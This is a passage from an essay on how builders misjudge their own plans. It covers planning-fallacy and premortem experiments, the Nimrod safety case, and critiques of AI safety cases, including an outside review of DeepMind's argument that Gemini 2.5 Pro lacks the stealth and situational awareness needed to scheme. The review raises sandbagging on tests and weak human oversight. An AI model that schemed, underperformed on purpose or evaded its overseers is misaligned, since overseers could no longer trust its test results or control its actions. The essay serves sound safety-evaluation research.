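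The students may have ignored their worst-case stories because the stories seemed implausible. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore asked 109 students for three different stories and let them choose how pessimistic to make them. The students' real predictions followed the first story, which was usually the most hopeful. On average, they expected to finish 1.8 days early but finished 1.0 days early, close to the 0.9 days implied by their third stories. In the third experiment, with 100 students, the order of the best and worst cases made no difference to accuracy, and neither order worked better than writing no stories.

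In the fourth experiment, Newby-Clark and colleagues tested plausibility directly by asking 98 students to write about completing their tax returns and to make the events either likely or unlikely. Students who wrote a likely story about finishing early predicted they would finish 19.5 days before the deadline, compared with 11.9 days for those who wrote an unlikely one. But students ignored bad outcomes even when they found them credible, since those who wrote a likely story about finishing at the last minute predicted much the same date as those who wrote an unlikely one.

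In the last experiment, 98 other students each read one of these stories and predicted when its author would finish. They took the pessimistic stories seriously, but that did not make their predictions accurate.

| Story the observer read | Observer's average prediction | When the authors finished, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 20.4 days before the deadline | 10.9 days before |
| Pessimistic | 6.1 days before | 13.4 days before |

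The observers relied heavily on the story they read, even though they knew the experimenters had told its author which kind to write. This is a good reason to have someone other than the builder judge a breaker's story. It also suggests that an outsider who reads only failure stories will become too pessimistic.

Newby-Clark and colleagues concluded that people disregard bad scenarios about their own work because they want it to go well. They acknowledged that the two groups also differed in other ways, such as how much the observers knew about the authors. Feeling in control may matter too. In earlier studies, imagining an unwelcome result did change people's forecasts of an election or of their own job search, where they had less control than over an assignment. A student who imagines her computer crashing can assume she will borrow a friend's, just as an AI developer can assume she will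 fix any fault a critic describes.

### Considering the opposite

People tend to think a study is better designed if they like its conclusion. *Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments, with 150 participants in total, on reducing this kind of bias. In the first, the researchers gave people with firm views on the death penalty evidence for and against the claim that it deters murder. They told some participants to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. This reduced bias more than telling people to be fair and unbiased. The second experiment had a similar result when people chose questions to test an impression of someone's personality.

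The instruction to "be fair" doesn't much help someone who already thinks she is. The other instruction gives her a specific question to answer. For example, a researcher who is impressed when a model passes an honesty test can ask whether she would have called the test unrealistic if the model had failed.

Listing reasons against one's own answer can also help. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, gave people questions with two possible answers. In their first experiment, people who listed reasons for and against each answer were less overconfident than people who listed none. The second experiment did not reproduce that result, but reasons against an answer affected people's confidence more than reasons for it, perhaps because they had already thought of the reasons in its favour.

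Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found a similar benefit among experts in a study of anchoring, in which a suggested number pulls people's estimates towards it. Experts who listed arguments against the suggested number were less influenced by it.

The method failed in a setting closer to the AI case. *Insightful or Wishful* (2010) surveyed 481 American lawyers with cases heading for trial. Each set a minimum goal and estimated the chance of reaching it. The lawyers were overconfident overall. Some had first listed reasons why they might fail, but their estimates were no better calibrated, meaning their stated chances matched their actual success rate no more closely. More experienced lawyers weren't better calibrated either. Like the students with their assignments, the lawyers were predicting the result of their own work, whereas people answering general-knowledge questions have little reason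 to prefer one answer.

Hu and Simmons (2023) found that asking people to give a probability to every possible outcome usually made them more overconfident, contrary to the researchers' expectations. In ten studies, participants predicted sports results or other participants' preferences, and some first spread probabilities over the full range of outcomes. Doing so apparently reinforced what they already believed. A researcher who fills in a detailed table of risks may likewise finish it more confident in her original view, especially if, as in the fault-tree experiment, she does not notice what is missing from the table.

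It may be more useful to imagine someone else's answer. *On an effective and efficient method for exploiting the wisdom of the inner crowd* reports experiments in which people estimated a quantity, then estimated it again from another person's perspective. Taking the other perspective reduced error more for people who had been more confident in their first estimates. Their confidence had no detectable relation to their accuracy, so confident people had as much error to correct as anyone else. This gives some support to writing out the pessimist's view before judging a proposal, as in the ideological Turing test, although a numerical estimate is much simpler than an argument about AI.

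### The premortem

The psychologist Gary Klein developed the premortem for teams about to start a project. The leader tells everyone to assume that the plan has failed spectacularly. Working alone, each member then writes down possible reasons for the failure, including ones they would normally leave unsaid because of politeness or office politics. Members take turns reading out one reason each until all have been listed, and the manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

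Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) describes a military project to build software for planning air campaigns. During the premortem, someone who had been silent until then said that the algorithms would not run well on the laptops people used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would solve the problem but had been reluctant to mention it. In this case, the exercise mainly made people willing to say what they already knew.

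Many descriptions of the premortem claim that it makes people 30 per cent better at identifying the reasons for future outcomes. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) repeats the figure in its advice to people who build AI systems. The figure comes from a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, which Klein summarised as showing a 30 per cent gain in people's ability to identify reasons correctly. The paper found that people gave about 30 per cent more reasons for an event when they imagined it had certainly happened than when they imagined it might happen. It did not assess the quality of the reasons, as Collins points out in *The premortem*, so the extra ones could all be bad.

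Collins reports that Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) later tested the premortem itself by having 178 students assess a plan for a university lockdown during a flu epidemic, each using one of five methods. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. The students then proposed solutions, and confidence rose most in the premortem group. This could be a problem for AI safety if a team regains its confidence by writing down fixes that nobody has tested.

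Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, asked 53 students to assess a university's plan to make people change their passwords after a possible security breach. Some students did a premortem, some imagined that the plan had succeeded, and others did an unrelated task. Only the premortem lowered confidence significantly more than the unrelated task did. In a second experiment, with 43 students, groups and individuals lost about the same amount of confidence, though a sample that small could easily miss a moderate difference.

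A group can also make optimism worse. *Collaborative planning and prediction* describes three studies in which people predicted when they would finish group projects. Their predictions became more optimistic after they discussed the project, because the discussion focused on how to succeed. Klein's rule that people write down their reasons before they speak may help prevent this, but none of these experiments tested that step on its own.

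The best evidence that premortems help people find good reasons a plan might fail comes from a 2016 experiment described by Collins. Gallop and Bischoff gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had exploded only on contact. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. A panel that did not know which method each team had used scored the risks for creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found more risks that scored well on both, and proposed better changes to the plan. They also found more of the serious risks that the planners in the real case had missed.

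*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 participants predicted basketball or American football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less confident than those who imagined succeeding. But they blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, than on their own skill or effort. They were also no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

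An AI company's premortem could go the same way if its staff blamed an imagined disaster on a reckless competitor or a slow government. Both are realistic dangers, but the company can do much more about its own tests. The person running the exercise could ask everyone to name at least one cause the team could have prevented.

Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. In Veinott and colleagues' experiment, as in Keysor and colleagues', everyone assessed the same plan, so neither could show whether a premortem helps people tell a good plan from a bad one. Suppose three of ten proposals will work and a reviewer gives each a 60 per cent chance. The Brier score measures her accuracy as the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so a lower score is better.

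| Reviewer's forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 60% for every proposal | 0.3 × 0.4² + 0.7 × 0.6² = 0.30 |
| 40% for every proposal | 0.3 × 0.6² + 0.7 × 0.4² = 0.22 |
| 60% for the three that work, 20% for the others | 0.3 × 0.4² + 0.7 × 0.2² ≈ 0.08 |

If a premortem moves the reviewer from the first row to the second, she becomes more accurate but still can't choose between the proposals. To choose between them, she needs an exercise that moves her to the third row. If seven of the ten proposals were going to work, lowering every forecast from 60 to 40 per cent would worsen her score from 0.22 to 0.30.

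### Assigned and real dissent

A group can also appoint a devil's advocate to argue against its plan, whether or not she agrees with it. In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared this with two other ways for a small group to decide on a business strategy. In dialectical inquiry, one side proposes a plan and the other a rival based on opposite assumptions. In the consensus method, the group talks until it agrees.

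Both kinds of organised disagreement produced better recommendations and better underlying assumptions than consensus did. Dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were more willing to work together again. Teams that would benefit from an appointed critic may therefore be reluctant to keep one.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of such experiments supported devil's advocacy more clearly than dialectical inquiry. Many of the experiments used a comparison group that received an expert's plan with no criticism of it. These comparisons show that some criticism is better than none, but not that an appointed critic is as good as someone who really disagrees.

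In 2001, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared a group member who sincerely held a minority view with three versions of a devil's advocate. They found that the sincere dissenter stimulated better thinking than any of them. A likely reason is that other people can treat a devil's advocate's objections as part of a game, and that she has less reason to persist once they have answered her. Someone who plays both builder and breaker has the same problem. She can still use the builder and breaker method to find flaws, but if she finds none, she should not assume that a pessimist would find none either.

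Developers can assign a language model to criticise a plan and quickly get fifty objections. But the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study mostly responded to their AI reviewers by adding caveats, and the students in Newby-Clark and colleagues' study also did not use the unfavourable information they had. Better AI critics would therefore help only if someone is prepared to drop a plan because of the problems those critics find.

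A critic also needs skill at finding flaws, and there is little evidence on how people acquire it. Premortems and devil's advocacy mainly encourage people to notice possible flaws. Many of the experiments counted objections or measured confidence, so they provide little evidence of how well people evaluate a flaw, which they must do to judge whether a suspicion is worth acting on. Schoenmakers and colleagues' interviews with security professionals cannot show whether people can learn the security mindset or mostly have it from the start.

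### Eight weeks of disagreement about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran the most relevant exercise with people who really disagreed. Its 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Twenty-two people took part over eight weeks in spring 2023. Half were AI experts who were concerned about AI. The other half were sceptics, most of them superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events a few months or years ahead.

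The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 per cent to 20, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 per cent to 0.12. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the two medians still differed by a factor of more than 150.

The institute found some evidence against the simplest explanation, that the two sides had not engaged with or understood each other's arguments. The participants disagreed more about what would happen in the long run, and about how to approach the question. Many sceptics thought that predicting disaster was an extraordinary claim that needed strong evidence, and that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group was more inclined to see disaster as a natural result of building something more capable than people.

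The groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that AI would cause human extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement about this century therefore seems to be about how soon the harm would come and how extreme it would be.

The participants also looked for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty.

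It is harder to find a good crux than it seems. Suppose two people estimate the chance of disaster at a and b, where a is higher, and both think there is a probability q that a test will show something alarming. They would revise their estimates to a₁ and b₁ if it did, and to a₀ and b₀ if it did not. If each is consistent, the average of her revised estimates must equal her present one, so the gap they should expect after the test is

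q(a₁ − b₁) + (1 − q)(a₀ − b₀) = a − b.

If two people agree on how likely each result of a test is, the gap they should expect between their views afterwards is the same as the gap they have now. One result might bring them closer, but only if the other would push them further apart. They can expect the test to reduce their disagreement only if they also disagree about how it will turn out.

Suppose a concerned researcher puts the chance of disaster at 20 per cent and the chance that a test gives an alarming result at 60 per cent. An alarming result would raise her estimate of disaster to 25 per cent, and any other result would lower it to 12.5. A sceptic gives the alarming result only a 10 per cent chance, and his estimate of disaster will stay close to zero either way. If the result is not alarming, the gap between them narrows from about 20 points to about 12.5. If it is alarming, the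 gap widens to about 24, unless the sceptic changes his mind much more than assumed here. People looking for a crux should therefore ask both sides to predict the result of each test, as well as how they would respond to it.

The exercise had only 22 participants, so it cannot show how most experts would respond to such a discussion, and it predates the AI systems of the past three years. The superforecasters had good records on short-range questions, but nobody has a record on questions about 2100. The exercise does show that a long, serious discussion can leave most of a disagreement about AI in place, so a developer who consults a pessimist for an afternoon cannot count on ending up in agreement with him.

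### Judging a proposal without early feedback

The students in the planning experiments found out within three weeks whether they were right. Someone with a plan for aligning a superintelligence may wait years for a result, and by then it may be too late to change the plan. However, feedback doesn't guarantee good judgement. *Overconfidence persists despite years of accurate, precise, public, and continuous feedback* surveyed 3,388 rated chess players from 22 countries, who had played in tournaments for an average of almost 19 years. They were still overconfident, even though they could see from their ratings how good they were.

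The ratings at least let the researchers measure the error. If a premortem makes an AI company less confident that it can control its next generation of models, nobody has a similar scale to check whether its new estimate is better. The findings about lower confidence therefore apply poorly to AI proposals.

The finding that people ignore bad scenarios about their own plans probably carries over better, since it doesn't depend on how quickly people get feedback. AI developers have a much larger stake in their plans than a student has in an essay, and they may feel just as much in control. No one has run the experiment with AI researchers, though, and their colleagues criticise them more often than most students' friends do.

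One of the more successful remedies for the planning fallacy was to use past experience. In one study, Buehler and colleagues asked people to work out when they would finish a task if it went as such tasks usually did, and then to describe how that could happen. The participants' predictions became more accurate, though Newby-Clark and colleagues note that the reminder of past experience, rather than writing another scenario, may have caused the improvement.

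Nobody has aligned a superintelligence before, so there is no base rate to start from. People also disagree about whether the task is more like building bridges or designing ciphers, and the two comparisons would give very different answers. But parts of a plan often have a track record. A developer who relies on a new defence against malicious prompts can look up how many similar defences survived their first outside test, and one who trusts her predictions about the next model can check how accurate her last five were.

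Gallop and Bischoff's result also applies best to the familiar parts of a proposal. Their panel knew which risks the torpedo's planners had missed, because the project had already happened. The experienced engineers on the premortem teams could draw on what they knew of similar projects. A premortem on an AI company's test environment can likewise draw on years of experience in computer security. People imagining how a superintelligence might deceive its overseers have no such experience, and no panel knows which risks they have missed.

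The experiments on real dissent probably carry over too, because they concern how people treat one another's objections, whatever the subject. But an organisation may not want to record objections to its plans. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who used premortems in US defence planning, warned that the results could leak to the press or Congress and weaken support for a strategy. They also worried that participants would water down a plan in a futile effort to remove every risk. So they held their premortems quietly, in a small trusted group, and kept no written record. An AI company has similar reasons for secrecy, but if it keeps no record of the objections, outsiders cannot check whether it answered them.

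## What have critics found in safety cases written by the builders?

A safety case should give outsiders a record of the objections to a system and the answers to them. But the people who write it have usually built the system or want to use it, so they would like it to be safe. The consequences are clearest in an aircraft accident, because investigators could compare the safety case with the aircraft.

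### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. The crew could not reach the fire, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the inquiry and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling, run back along the fuselage and leaked into a bay that contained a very hot air pipe.

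The Ministry of Defence already had a safety case for the Nimrod, most of it written by the manufacturer, BAE Systems. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's executive summary, which says that BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". The two groups overlapped, and hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot pipe, was in both.

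Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the people working on the safety case treated it as paperwork. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the refuelling equipment had been permanently fitted only since about 1989 and the RAF had begun to use its ageing Nimrods more heavily in the late 1990s. Haddon-Cave also thought that the bursting of a related hot-air duct in another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call".

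The Ministry of Defence's manual on aircraft safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, lists several of the mistakes.

| What the safety case relied on | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system would detect and put out a fire in the bay. | The bay had no such system. |
| The hot pipe was in use only while the engines started. | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight. |
| Insulation kept the surface of the pipe cooler. | The insulation had gaps, and some of it was in poor condition. |
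| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours. | By 2006 the operational aircraft had about one such leak a fortnight. |

Read as a rate per aircraft, the leak estimate could be right only if the fleet flew 26 million hours a year, the equivalent of about 3,000 aircraft flying day and night.

The people who flew and repaired Nimrods could have corrected most of these errors. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

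The official checks failed as well. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open. The ministry's project team did not read the company's reports carefully and later classed the fire hazard as "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of the reports. BAE Systems (2009) said it deeply regretted the deaths and had already learned from its mistakes and made improvements.

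Haddon-Cave thought the problem went well beyond one aircraft. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, he called military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies, in which the writers argued that equipment was safe without asking what might make it unsafe. He also recalled a former railway inspector's complaint, in an earlier inquiry into a rail crash, that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

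### Trying to show that a system is unsafe

Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, blames the method as well as the people who used it. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she argues that people can always produce an argument and evidence that something is safe, whether or not it is. Anyone who sets out to prove a system safe will focus on the supporting evidence. She therefore does not want regulators to certify a system based on an argument that it is safe.

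Leveson also overstates the Nimrod inquiry's findings when she says it placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave blamed design flaws, spending cuts and poor management too. He wanted the ministry to keep safety cases and called them "invaluable" when people use them properly.

Her remedy is to have reviewers try to show that the system is unsafe rather than safe. They may still be biased, but their bias will then lead them towards faults.

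Leveson developed a method called STPA (System Theoretic Process Analysis) for this purpose. Analysts map who or what controls each part of a system. They then state the conditions that must hold to prevent an accident, and look for situations in which those conditions would fail. For the Nimrod, one condition would be that fuel must never reach a surface hot enough to ignite it. An analyst who asked how fuel could get there might have thought of an overflow during refuelling, a leaking coupling, or hot air damaging a seal, which are the three sources of fuel that the inquiry considered viable.

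*MASSC Issue 3* concludes from the inquiry that it is at least as likely as not that nothing on the aircraft failed. In that case, the valve released fuel as its designers intended, and the pipe was hot because it was working. A search for broken parts might therefore have missed the most likely cause.

Leveson reports a similar result from a new American missile defence system. Analysts who were not advocates for the system used STPA to look for ways it could launch a missile by accident. They found so many that its testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of the scenarios, every component worked as intended. This is good evidence that STPA finds faults others have missed, although it comes from Leveson, who developed the method.

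The remedy includes no rule for when to stop looking for dangers. No aircraft is perfectly safe, so a determined critic will always find some way for one to crash. Somebody still has to decide which dangers are small enough to accept and explain why, and that explanation, once written down, is very close to a safety case.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) limits the term "safety case" to an argument for why a system is safe, so criticism has to come from outside the safety case. Leveson's opponents want the case itself to include it.

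Her paper also claims that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson noted in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that this "bold statement" had attracted particular attention after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The higher rates are weak evidence against safety cases, because offshore drilling is dangerous and regulators may require safety cases in an industry for that very reason. A fairer test would compare accident rates in one industry before and after it adopted safety cases, and account for other changes.

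### Building the criticism in

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, reply that some of the objections rest on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write a safety case only after finishing the system. They accept that confirmation bias is a real risk and that, for most safety activities, nobody has established whether they work or are worth the cost. Leveson likewise sees almost no evidence that safety cases are effective.

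Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", so that their authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. He agreed with two engineers at the University of York, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, that authors should argue that "the risks are controlled" and say where they still need to act. People can easily adopt a new name without thinking differently, and the ministry's manual still uses the old one.

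Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, gives critics a larger role. Under this method, a safety case consists of claims, the arguments for them and the evidence. Everyone involved then looks for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a claim if they were true. The aim is "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion.

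The Nimrod's engineers could have applied this to the claim that a suppression system would limit the damage from a fire in the bay. One defeater is that the bay might have no such system, which they could have checked by looking. Another is that the system might not work quickly enough against burning fuel, which would have needed a test. They would then have had to show that each doubt was wrong, change the aircraft, or accept the remaining risk openly and say how large it was, so a safety case with 40 per cent of its hazards open could not have passed.

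People can list defeaters and still miss how serious they are together, because someone who considers small doubts one at a time may dismiss them all, even when they add up to a large one.

A counter-case helps because its author has to combine the doubts into one structured argument that the safety case does not justify its conclusion, which gives the builders something definite to answer. It works best when someone other than the builders writes it, since authors tend to miss their own faults and a critic assigned to disagree usually presses less hard than one who actually does.

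### Safety cases for AI

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), researchers at the University of York compare safety cases for advanced AI with those engineers have written since 1965, when Britain introduced them for nuclear power. They find that AI researchers have borrowed the name and much of the notation but left out much of the practice.

Critics mainly complain that AI safety cases often start too late. Engineers begin a safety case at the start of development and update it until the system goes out of use, so that it can change the design. Most of the AI work concerns a finished model that a developer wants to release. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where an engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds at it are only part of the argument. In much of the AI literature,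 a model counts as safe because its developer looked for problems at the end and did not find any.

Ibrahim Habli also co-wrote the reply to Leveson, which rejected the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end. He and his new co-authors now say that AI developers do more or less that. So the objection, though unfair to good engineering practice, seems much fairer when applied to AI.

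Writing a safety case late adds to the pressure on its authors. If a serious flaw turns up after a company has spent heavily on a model, the company has to retrain the model, restrict it or explain the flaw away. Kelly called a safety case that explains flaws away an "apologetic safety case".

Feakins and colleagues also criticise an outline of a safety case for linking evidence directly to the claim that an AI poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without an argument in between. Without that argument, readers cannot see the assumptions behind the claim, for instance that the testers tried as hard as a real attacker would.

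Ryan Greenblatt suggested that AI developers forget about safety cases and concentrate on collecting evidence. The York researchers reply that engineers already collect evidence about risks throughout development, and that this is what a safety case is for. They worry that without it, AI companies will produce "paper safety", documents that only confirm a decision somebody has already made.

The comparison with engines is limited because engineers specify how an engine should work, while much of a model's behaviour comes from training rather than detailed design. Developers can still make earlier decisions that matter, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data, but they will have to rely on testing the finished product more than an aircraft engineer does.

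Feakins and colleagues are also sceptical of a recommendation that regulators review "risk cases" alongside safety cases. They point out that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. This seems a poor reason to reject counter-cases, because Haddon-Cave wanted a different kind of main document, whereas a counter-case is a second document that argues against the first.

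### An outside review of Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company did not try to show that the model was aligned, which would have been much harder.

A team of outsiders then used Assurance 2.0 to look for flaws in the argument (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*). Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, which came to four person-months in total. They followed Leveson's advice and tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

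They took the following steps:

1. They read about safety cases and the method.
2. Each reviewer read DeepMind's paper alone and noted concerns.
3. They examined the scope and purpose of the safety case and checked its logic.
4. They built a model of the system under discussion.
5. They worked out routes by which it could lead to severe harm.
6. They weighed the evidence and looked for counter-examples to the underlying theory.
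7. They wrote counter-cases.

Reading alone first helped the reviewers form their concerns independently. Barrett and colleagues also advise reviewers to work out the risks for themselves before looking at the developer's list, because otherwise they may overlook risks it leaves out.

The main argument has a simple form. DeepMind claimed that severe harm of this kind (H) requires two abilities. The model would need to be as good as the most skilled people at avoiding notice, which we can call stealth (S), and it would need enough awareness of its own situation (A). It then claimed that the model lacked at least one of them:

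H → (S ∧ A)

¬S ∨ ¬A

therefore ¬H.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so a critic has to attack one of them. It is worth finding out which is weaker before anyone does more tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tests leave a 20 per cent chance that the model has each ability, and that these chances are independent. The chance that it has both is then 4 per cent. But if there is also a 30 per cent chance that severe harm does not require both, the probability that both premises are true is only 0.70 × 0.96, or about 67 per cent. Perfect tests would raise that only to 70 per cent.

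The reviewers first examined what the safety case covered. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They could not tell whether "the model" included the tools and memory it would have when deployed. "Internal deployment" might have meant a small research team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also asked how long the argument would remain valid, since developers are trying to improve some of the abilities it ruled out.

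The reviewers then challenged the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. DeepMind had supported it with the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning by analogy behind that claim. They offered two counter-examples in which a bad change passed through a company's normal controls without anyone having to hide anything. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes.

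CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. Both incidents were accidents, so they do not show that an employee could have caused the same damage on purpose without concealing it. But DeepMind's claim was very strong, and it is hard to maintain after a single ordinary update has done that much harm.

The reviewers weighed the test results by asking how much more likely the evidence would be if a claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model without some ability would fail a test 95 per cent of the time, and a model with it would fail 30 per cent of the time. A failure then multiplies the odds that the model lacks the ability by about 3.2, raising a reader's confidence from 50 per cent to 76 per cent. But if the test leaves out tools that the model would have in real use, even a model with the ability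 might fail 80 per cent of the time. The same failure would then raise the reader's confidence only to 54 per cent.

Barrett and colleagues expressed these judgements in words because they considered numbers too subjective. They found "moderate" support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the two abilities on DeepMind's own tests, but only "weak" support for the claim that it lacked them in actual use. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence thought the process had made them examine it carefully, but they did not find the ratings themselves directly useful.

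The team also wrote three counter-cases:

- **The tests cannot carry the conclusion.** They covered a narrow range of tasks, and DeepMind had not ruled out that the model did badly on purpose. Tests show what a model does in particular tasks, whereas the safety case was about what it is unable to do.
- **Human oversight may be weaker than the argument needs.** DeepMind did not say exactly what the oversight consisted of. AI systems can work faster than employees and produce more than people can read, and copies can all make the same mistake. The people checking them get tired and may trust the machine too much.
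- **Testing the product is not enough.** Regulators of aircraft, cars and medical devices also examine how a company develops its products and manages safety. DeepMind's argument was only about the model.

These criticisms would be serious if anyone had used the safety case to approve a deployment, but the reviewers could not establish that anyone had. DeepMind may have meant the paper only as exploratory research. The reviewers still judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, so some of what they called gaps may be things a research paper doesn't need to contain. They also praised DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly, publishing its tests and listing some defeaters itself, which made the paper easier to criticize than a vaguer one would have been.

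The reviewers also did not test their method on a safety case known to be good, so we cannot tell how often it would condemn a good one. Barrett and colleagues say that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind.

### Testing an argument and testing its conclusion

Barrett and colleagues showed that DeepMind's argument was not enough to establish that Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe. They did not show that the model was dangerous, and DeepMind's conclusion could still be true.

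METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models in October 2025, its report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, and a further risk report in May 2026. In the May review, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence inadequate to establish it.

| Safety argument | What critics found in the argument | What they found about the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nimrod, completed in 2005 | Major errors and hazards left open | It was false. |
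| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Gaps, judged by the standard for a deployment decision | They did not settle it. |
| Anthropic's risk report, reviewed in May 2026 | Evidence inadequate to establish the conclusion | METR accepted it. |

METR's verdict in May is consistent, because a reviewer may have reasons of her own to believe a conclusion, such as tests she has run or a general view of what current models can do. But those reasons may not apply to the next model, and people who read only the conclusion will not notice when they stop applying.

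Suppose a reviewer is 95 per cent confident that a model poses little risk. The developer's report contains evidence that is 1.5 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is not. Her odds rise from 19:1 to 28.5:1, or about 97 per cent confidence. A year later, before reading the report on a much more capable model, she is only 60 per cent confident that it poses little risk. Evidence of the same strength raises her confidence to 69 per cent. To reach 97 per cent again, she would need evidence about 20 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is not.

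In the first year, she and the developer agree about the risk, and the report's weakness barely affects anyone's decision. That is still the best time to point out the weakness, because the developer can improve its methods before it has to depend on them.

A reviewer should say whether the evidence in the report would convince someone who had no other reason to believe the conclusion. She should separately say what she believes herself, and why. If she gives only her own view, the developer can quote her agreement with the conclusion as if it were approval of the argument.

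Testing the conclusion requires different work. Someone could have tested the conclusion of the Nimrod safety case without reading it, by opening the bay and looking for the fire suppression system. For an AI model, testers can give it the tools it would have in real use and try to produce the behaviour that the developer considers impossible. The conclusion is false if they succeed. Failure is some evidence for it, but how much depends on the testers' skill and on how closely the test resembles real use.

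### Access, time and the choice of reviewer

Barrett and colleagues worked almost entirely from published documents, though DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and they let it comment on a draft near the end. They therefore spent much of their time building models of the system and its risks that DeepMind may already have had. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing information before continuing. They contrast their limited contact with METR's work.

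Outsiders will sometimes need confidential information, for example about security. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers say when they have withheld evidence, explain what part it plays in the argument, and let trusted reviewers see it under controlled conditions. Readers still have to trust those reviewers, but they know which claims they cannot check themselves.

Time is a harder problem, because a single round of criticism took four person-months, with no reply from the developer and no follow-up review. The review came out in April 2026, about ten months after the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by then its main use was to improve later safety cases. A developer planning to release a model within weeks would probably have to involve reviewers much earlier or pay for a larger team. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether a quicker review is possible.

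The developer's power to choose its reviewer can also distort the result. Suppose any one reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of approving a flawed safety case. If the developer shows the case privately to three reviewers and publishes only a favourable review, it has a 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, chance of getting one, provided that the reviewers' judgements are independent. With ten reviewers the chance is 97 per cent, even if all ten are honest. The developer could guard against this by naming the reviewer in advance and agreeing to publish the review whatever it says.

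Reviewers who want more work from a company, or fear losing access to it, also have a reason to be lenient. QinetiQ was meant to be the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, but Haddon-Cave found that it never clarified its role, sent someone inadequately briefed to a critical meeting and asked no intelligent questions. A regulator could reduce these incentives by choosing the reviewers and paying them from a common fund.

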